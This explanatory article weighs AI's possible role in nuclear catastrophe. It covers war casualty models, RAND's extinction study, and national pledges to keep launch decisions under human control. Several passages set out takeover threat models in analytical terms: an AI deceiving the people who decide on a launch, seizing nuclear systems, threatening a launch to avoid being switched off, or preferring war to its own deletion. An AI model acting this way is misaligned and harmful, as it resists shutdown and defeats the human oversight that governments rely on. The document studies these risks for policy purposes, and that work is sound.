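A nuclear warhead does the same damage whether a president, a language model or a faulty warning program caused the launch. The number of deaths depends mostly on how many warheads explode and where. Intelligence matters more before the launch, when an attacker has to get control of the weapons, and afterwards, if the attacker also wants to kill the survivors.

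Killing everyone is far harder than causing a catastrophe, but people often treat the two as the same. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that when people estimate the chance of "doom" from AI, some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would still leave about 82 million alive, roughly the population of Germany.

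### How many people would die?

Xia and colleagues (2022) combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate deaths from nuclear wars of different sizes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites their main results: over 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The table shows four of their six scenarios. Each war lasts a week and the warheads hit cities. (The Hiroshima bomb had a power of about 15 kilotons.)

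| War | Warheads | Power of each | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, small | 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, medium | 250 | 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan, large | 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
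| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, each warhead directly kills 270,000 people on average. The fleet of 10,000 armed drones in the earlier example killed 2,000 people in total. An AI with authority over a single small warhead could therefore do far more harm than one with a huge drone fleet.

Most of the victims would die of hunger, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. Burning cities would send soot above the rain clouds, where rain couldn't wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot and make it rise higher, and the ground below would be darker and colder for years, an effect called nuclear winter. After the largest war, the world's main crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories within three or four years. After the smallest, the drop would be about 7 per cent, still larger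 than any since the UN's records began in 1961. The soot would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) predicts more sunburn and more deaths from skin cancer, though famine would kill far more people.

The famine figures depend on politics as well as the weather. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop exporting food and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds animals. They also calculate that if the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and fed no crops to livestock, everybody could eat after the 500-warhead war, though not after the largest war. Most of the 2.5 billion deaths listed for the 500-warhead war would then be avoidable, but governments would have to cooperate unusually well just after a nuclear war.

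Even the largest war in the study would leave about a billion survivors, counting both kinds of death and starting from the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. Many of the survivors would be in places such as Australia, where the models suggest that wheat would keep growing.

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist, gives similar proportions in the abstract of a CISAC lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions and thinks environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. Toon was one of Xia's co-authors, so his figures aren't an independent check.

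### How much soot would there be?

Xia and colleagues took their estimates of how much soot a war would produce from earlier work, then calculated the effects. Newer studies often do the same. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes research at the University of Exeter on a small nuclear conflict at the border between Ukraine and Russia. The research starts from 5 million tonnes of soot and predicts that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, with effects lasting about six years. If the war produced much less soot, the cooling would also be much smaller.

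Other scientists expect much less soot. *Extinction of the human species* cites Reisner and colleagues, whose models produce less soot, spread it less widely, and predict milder consequences. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, since a country is less likely to strike first if the smoke would starve its own people. That possible interest is a reason to examine the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show their soot estimates are wrong. Many of the university scientists also hope their findings will discourage a first strike.

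Measurements settle only part of the dispute. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose high into the atmosphere and stayed there for months, which confirms that sunlight can lift smoke. But the fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war. The smoke also came from trees, and Toon notes that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

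The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee ran no models and left out radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people would respond. Modern building materials may burn differently from those in the cities bombed in the Second World War, and rubble may burn differently from standing houses. The committee thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's.

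The committee warned that uncertainty accumulates from one stage to the next. Suppose the best estimate for a war is 40 million tonnes of soot, but that three quantities could each be half or twice as large as expected: the material that burns, the share of it that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. (These numbers are illustrative.) The total could then be anywhere between:

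40 ÷ 2³ = 5 million tonnes

40 × 2³ = 320 million tonnes

This range runs from the smallest war in the table to more than twice the largest. The extremes are unlikely, because all three errors would have to be in the same direction. The National Academies concluded that nobody can yet predict the precise consequences of any particular nuclear war, and recommended that researchers systematically compare their models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the panel also asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) says the UN panel was still working in November 2026.

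The figure of 5 billion deaths therefore depends on thousands of warheads hitting cities, the fires producing as much soot as Xia assumed, and food trade stopping. The 360 million direct deaths don't depend on the soot, so even without nuclear winter, we should expect the largest war to kill more people in a week than both world wars combined.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

In May 2025, RAND Corporation researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team's starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

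The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try. It didn't count disasters that left enough survivors to rebuild the population. It then worked out how an AI might use each of three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change), and what obstacles it would face.

The team supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, a generous assumption since many are in storage. They still judged that some people would probably survive, because the explosions couldn't reach everyone and the fallout couldn't cover all the world's farmland. Even if the AI chose the targets that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much ash it would take to kill all humans. But the team's conclusion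 fits Xia's estimate of a billion survivors, and *Extinction of the human species* also concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

The team was more worried about pathogens. It thought engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, and that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team couldn't rule out extinction, but it couldn't say whether extinction was likely. An attacker would also need a great deal of practical skill, which AI did not measurably give the novices in the biology trial.

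Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, but the plan would be hard to hide. An attacker would need an industry nearly as large as the plastics industry, and scientists who monitor the air would have years to notice the gases.

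The study did not clearly uphold its hypothesis, although news reports often treated it as reassuring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the full report, which calls the greenhouse-gas scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. The report also warns that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population might not withstand the next natural disaster. A nuclear war that left a billion people alive could therefore still be a step towards extinction.

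### What would an AI need?

The RAND team found that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity.

| Requirement | What it mainly depends on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of extinction | Neither intelligence nor access | A clever system may have harmless aims, and a human user could supply a harmful one |
| Control of key physical systems | Access and authority | The AI must be able to operate weapons, laboratories or factories |
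| The ability to persuade people and hide | Intelligence | It needs human help, and must avoid discovery until it is too late to stop it |
| The ability to continue without humans | Access | Its power stations and computers must keep running while it looks for survivors |

Command of a nuclear arsenal would give an AI only part of the second of the four requirements. It would still need to aim for extinction, deceive people and keep its servers running. Intelligence could help with some of these, since a sufficiently persuasive AI might talk people into giving it factories and robots. RAND has separately warned that a software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The four requirements are therefore not fully independent, and a very capable AI might meet several at once.

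Vermeer argues that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four requirements. This seems too strong for the greenhouse gas scenario. In The Sociable's account of the report, that scenario requires an aim of extinction, control of large-scale chemical production and the ability to hide it, but not the ability to survive without humans. Gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI's own computers had stopped.

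Vermeer also writes that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That is true, but a nuclear war could start by accident. A warning program that mistook reflected sunlight for missiles would meet none of the four requirements, but if leaders believed the false alarm, it could start a war that killed billions of people.

### Does control require so many deaths?

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND team set the bar in the wrong place. An AI that wants power doesn't have to kill everyone. It has to frighten or weaken people until they stop resisting, and it could then exterminate them slowly if it wanted to. The reply gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam:

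1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01% of the population

The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extinction. But the bombs didn't conquer the country alone. German troops were already fighting in the Netherlands, and they occupied it after the surrender. Britain lost a larger share of its population to German bombing over the following year but didn't surrender. An AI with missiles and no army could destroy a city, but it would still need soldiers, officials or robots to govern the survivors.

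The Observatory also objects that the RAND team considered only three methods, and that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. This is logically right, because failing to find a way with three methods doesn't prove that no way exists. But a reader replies that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asks for an example of a better strategy. The Observatory answers that an AI already in control could use even primitive methods and take as long as it liked. That leaves the question of how the AI would gain control in the first place. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate the media and pay people with stolen money, but admits that this is speculative.

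Some of RAND's reasoning applies to any method of attack, because an AI would still have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in research stations, and would need energy and materials to do so. The study gives good reason to think that today's nuclear arsenals can't kill everyone, but much less reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't.

The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring of pandemics. He opposes shutting AI down, which he says makes sense only if people care little about its benefits. But someone could care a great deal about the benefits and still prefer to get them later and more safely. The Observatory says the full report treats two of its nuclear scenarios as serious risks: AI deceiving the people who can order a launch,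 and AI taking control of nuclear systems. Either scenario could justify urgent action even if it didn't threaten extinction.

### Would an AI avoid a nuclear war?

As long as an AI depends on people for its upkeep, it has a good reason not to start a nuclear war, which could destroy the electricity supply and chips it runs on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could cause electricity and water systems to fail far beyond the places hit. Chip production would be especially vulnerable because it depends on specialised factories and suppliers in several countries. A clever AI that wanted power would probably prefer to take over a working economy.

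This protection depends on the AI's aims and alternatives. Suppose an AI cares only about its own survival and estimates that it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war. It would avoid war as long as peace offered better odds. But if its operators were about to delete it and it had only a 5 per cent chance of escaping, war would give it a better chance of survival. An AI pursuing a military victory might not care about its own survival. It might also fire a few warheads at a distant country and expect its own data centres to be spared, which would be risky if that country or its allies could retaliate.

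Self-interest also can't prevent errors by a simple warning program, which doesn't plan ahead. Even an advanced system that wanted to survive could believe a false warning. If it thought enemy missiles were already coming, it would expect to lose its power supply whatever it did.

A self-interested AI could still threaten to launch. A threat leaves the power stations the AI needs intact, and it could get the AI more computers or stop people from switching it off. Leaders might decide the AI was bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy it too. But they would have to be very sure, since the AI could destroy a city if they were wrong.

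## Which rules keep nuclear decisions in human hands?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. No other country can enforce these statements, and they differ on what people should control. Some cover only the order to launch, while others also cover the information that leads to it.

The table draws on *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association, an American organisation, last reviewed in July 2026. The first five states are those that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises as nuclear powers. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The fact sheet lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

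| State | Where it made the statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and a joint paper with the US and France, 2022 | Political control "at all times", and all actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
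| France | The same joint paper, cited again in 2026 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| Russia | National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
| China | Statement with the US, 2024, and a white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Speech in Geneva, 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
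| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI, and a summit document it endorsed, 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons (it supports the principle and urges nuclear states to endorse it); the summit document adds all actions critical to informing and executing them |

In their 2026 reports before a conference to review the NPT, the American, Russian and French governments described their own policies, which they can change without anyone else's agreement.

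The word "informing" makes some of the promises much broader than others. It appears in the American, British and French promises, and in the document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which those three states and Pakistan endorsed. A program that selects which radar signals an officer sees is informing a decision, even if it has no part in the launch. In 2022 the American policy covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The sentence in the 2026 report omits those words, perhaps only for brevity, so one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. But the commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps to analyse and interpret data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear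 War* (2026). Using AI this way fits the promise only if people check its output.

Russia's position may depend on the state of the technology. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) quote the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical". His reason, that nobody had fully studied the AI involved, may not always hold.

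Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control over their use. The United States considered including it in an international declaration on military AI in 2023 but left it out. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states had objected in private, because a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

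### What have the United States and China agreed?

The American and Chinese governments met in California in 2023 for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and preferred to discuss American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as a trap.

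In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," he says, though he thinks it shows a shared intention. The sentence is also narrower than American policy, which covers informing the decision as well as making it.

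Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes enforcement or verification, and treats both as voluntary ways to reduce misunderstanding.

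Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A nuclear launch by AI with no human involved would break both versions. A cyberattack on a radar station carried out the same way might break only the broader one, but it could still start a nuclear crisis.

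No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) China's state news agency reported only a general remark by Xi, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

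On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said the declaration was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text, in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

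### What does American law add?

Congress put a version of the principle into section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. It declared that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". A president alone can't repeal an act of Congress, so this commitment should be harder to abandon than one in a policy paper.

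The wording covers what happens after the president decides. It would rule out software that sends launch orders without any human action, but it doesn't address software that persuades the president to give the order. It also states a policy without naming any system that the military is forbidden to build.

In 2023, members of Congress proposed a firmer rule, a bill to bar federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. A spending ban is easier to check than a principle because auditors can trace the spending. But this bill, too, was about the launch itself.

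### A decision in six minutes

Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to a reported attack. A warning program gives 94 per cent confidence that the attack is real. A planning program shows one option, marked "recommended". An officer on the call can read out the number but can't explain it, and nobody who built the warning program is there. The president approves the option, and the crews launch the missiles.

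A human was in the loop throughout. The programs could not have launched anything by themselves, so a software fault alone could not have started the war. The president could have refused, and historians would know who gave the order. These benefits alone would justify the rule.

But the rule doesn't ensure that the president understood the choice. The 94 per cent might be the chance that the attack is real, or it might only measure how closely the signals resemble the examples the program learned from. The second kind of score could be high even for a false alarm. The rule also doesn't require anyone to show him other options, such as waiting, or to give him a minimum time to think. Unlike Petrov in 1983, the president in this example has nothing to check the program's answer against.

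The case therefore satisfies the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on. It might violate the 2022 American policy, since choosing which options to show is surely critical to informing the decision. But an official could reply that people had approved the planning program years earlier and that an officer read its output aloud. Su and colleagues find that states have not yet specified which actions must stay in human hands, so nobody could say authoritatively which reading is right.

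The promises are also unclear about what happens after the first decision. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already near the enemy then searching for their own targets. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way, but if it built them, one approval could cover many separate attacks. Chris McGuire, who proposed a rule on AI and nuclear decisions while working at the White House in 2021, insists only that a human make the first decision. He expects people to delegate many later decisions once a nuclear war has started.

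### Could a safety target replace the rule?

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies think human control alone offers "little more than an illusion of safety". In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), they propose that countries agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year. Each country could then design its own system, with or without AI, as long as the risk stayed below that limit.

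The idea comes from nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark that a reactor's chance of having an accident that releases a lot of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1 million per year. Engineers estimate such risks with an event tree, which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. The table applies this method to false threat data from an AI, using invented figures.

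| | Officers check the original data | Officers usually trust the program |
|---|---|---|
| False reports per year | 1 | 1 |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Officers miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk of accidental launch per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Both arrangements have humans in the loop, but the second is 50 times as dangerous. If the leader also trusted the officers because they agreed with the program, the chance that he ordered a launch might rise to 1 in 2, making the yearly risk 1 in 400 even though two sets of people had approved the decision. The risk in both columns exceeds the limit of 1 in 10 million.

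The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the real figures. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves thousands of times, but nobody can repeatedly test how a president behaves when he believes missiles are coming. Saltini and Pan accept that countries might be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence, or might find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees. An event tree could also show which of two designs is safer, even if the absolute numbers were unreliable.

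### Making human control work in practice

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between countries must turn the broad principle into working safeguards. Others have suggested possible safeguards, several of which would have helped the president in the six-minute example.

In February 2026, more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy met in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists options that emerged from the meeting. One is to test the people and the software together under realistic conditions, since a program that does well alone may still mislead a tired officer. Another is to require a new review before anyone uses a program for a more sensitive task. Otherwise, software bought to summarise maintenance reports could gradually end up summarising missile warnings. The paper also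 warns against designs that automatically shorten the time for discussion in a crisis.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states identify the AI functions they find most dangerous and set safety standards for them. States could have independent reviews of whether their nuclear systems fail safely cover AI too, and build in a way to shut the AI down. They could also improve their crisis hotlines. For a quicker result, Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet, although Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. To prevent cheating, the ban might have to include autonomous vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

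A ban on a type of vehicle would be easier to check than a rule about software. Satellites can photograph a submarine base, and inspectors can count missiles. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes in a paper for the Washington meeting that nuclear inspections depend on accounting for uranium and plutonium. AI has no material that is as easy to count. People usually propose counting computing power, but a system's danger also depends on its data, training and design.

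Even if a government let foreign inspectors examine its launch software, they couldn't be sure the government would still be using the same program a week later. Showing them the code could also reveal weaknesses to an enemy, so no government is likely to offer. In the six-minute example, the code wouldn't show the important facts, which are how the officers used the software and how much they trusted it.

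Rivals could still partly check each other by describing their procedures, explaining their testing methods and inviting observers to exercises that use invented data. Bessent said the American and Chinese governments expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges can't prove that a government is keeping its promise, but they could help each side find mistakes in its own system. Both have a strong reason to do that, since an accidental launch by either could destroy both.

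### The case for letting AI help

Some people who support human control worry that strict rules would keep out useful software. McGuire calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. Vaddi thinks faster detection might give a president more time and more information. On this view, the president in the example has only six minutes because older systems were slow, and better software could give him nine.

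In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use AI to predict how an enemy would react to an attack. He would never let AI choose the action, and would treat its forecast as one input among several. In his example, the United States is considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base. The program gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in return, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Peters argues that if AI can make such predictions better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

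The difficulty is finding out whether it can. The example puts the total chance of a nuclear response at 12 per cent. Suppose the program had given the same figure in ten separate crises and nobody had used nuclear weapons in any of them. The chance of that would be:

if the true risk was 12 per cent each time: 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28%

if the true risk was 2 per cent each time: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

Ten peaceful crises would be only weak evidence that the program was too pessimistic, and few leaders would want more crises to test it. Human advisers' forecasts are also hard to check, so this is no reason to prefer them. But a president can ask an adviser what evidence would change her mind, and a figure like "68 per cent" can be mistaken for a measurement. AI forecasts can also be badly wrong, as Gemini 3 Flash's was when it played GPT-5.2 in Payne's game.

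Critics also doubt that faster software would give leaders more time. One speaker at the Washington meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because it lets diplomats talk and leaders reconsider. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, warns that a faster pace could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. Depending on the procedure, software could give the president nine minutes or let the military demand an answer in three. A rule could reserve the saved minutes for the president, but none of the seven states' statements includes one.

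The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Many at the Washington meeting thought the military could manage the risks of using AI for surveillance and intelligence, and Peters agrees that humans must make the decision. They disagree mainly about software that turns information into a recommendation or a forecast. The existing promises don't cover what such software may do.

### Which dangers do the rules leave out?

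The commitments address one of the four ways in which AI could contribute to a launch much better than the others.

| How AI could contribute | What the commitments do |
|---|---|
| A government gives it authority to launch | Seven states have spoken in favour of human control |
| It misleads the people who decide | Four states (the US, the UK, France and Pakistan) have backed human control over actions critical to informing the decision, but without saying which actions these are |
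| It breaks into a system or forges information | They don't prevent this, though the US–China channel could help to explain an incident |
| It provokes a crisis without touching nuclear weapons | They do very little, apart from encouraging governments to talk |

The promises are a sensible start for people who think danger comes mainly from access and authority. Governments can refuse to give a machine launch authority without first solving any problem in AI research, and they give up little by refusing because few of them want to grant it. But the same governments see military advantages in AI advisers, which would influence decisions without having authority over them.

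These commitments are less reassuring to people who fear that an AI's intelligence is dangerous in itself. They are political rather than legal and apply only to governments, so they don't restrain an AI that acts against its government's wishes. A very persuasive AI could also convince the president to order a nuclear strike, which wouldn't break the rule. The commitments don't limit how capable an AI may become.

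The US-China incident channel comes closest to dealing with intrusion. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two countries would be likely to use it if an AI agent accessed computers in either country without authorisation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents to them, because a government can report only what it knows about. Even that would not help until the company noticed the incident, which took OpenAI more than a month in the Medicare case.
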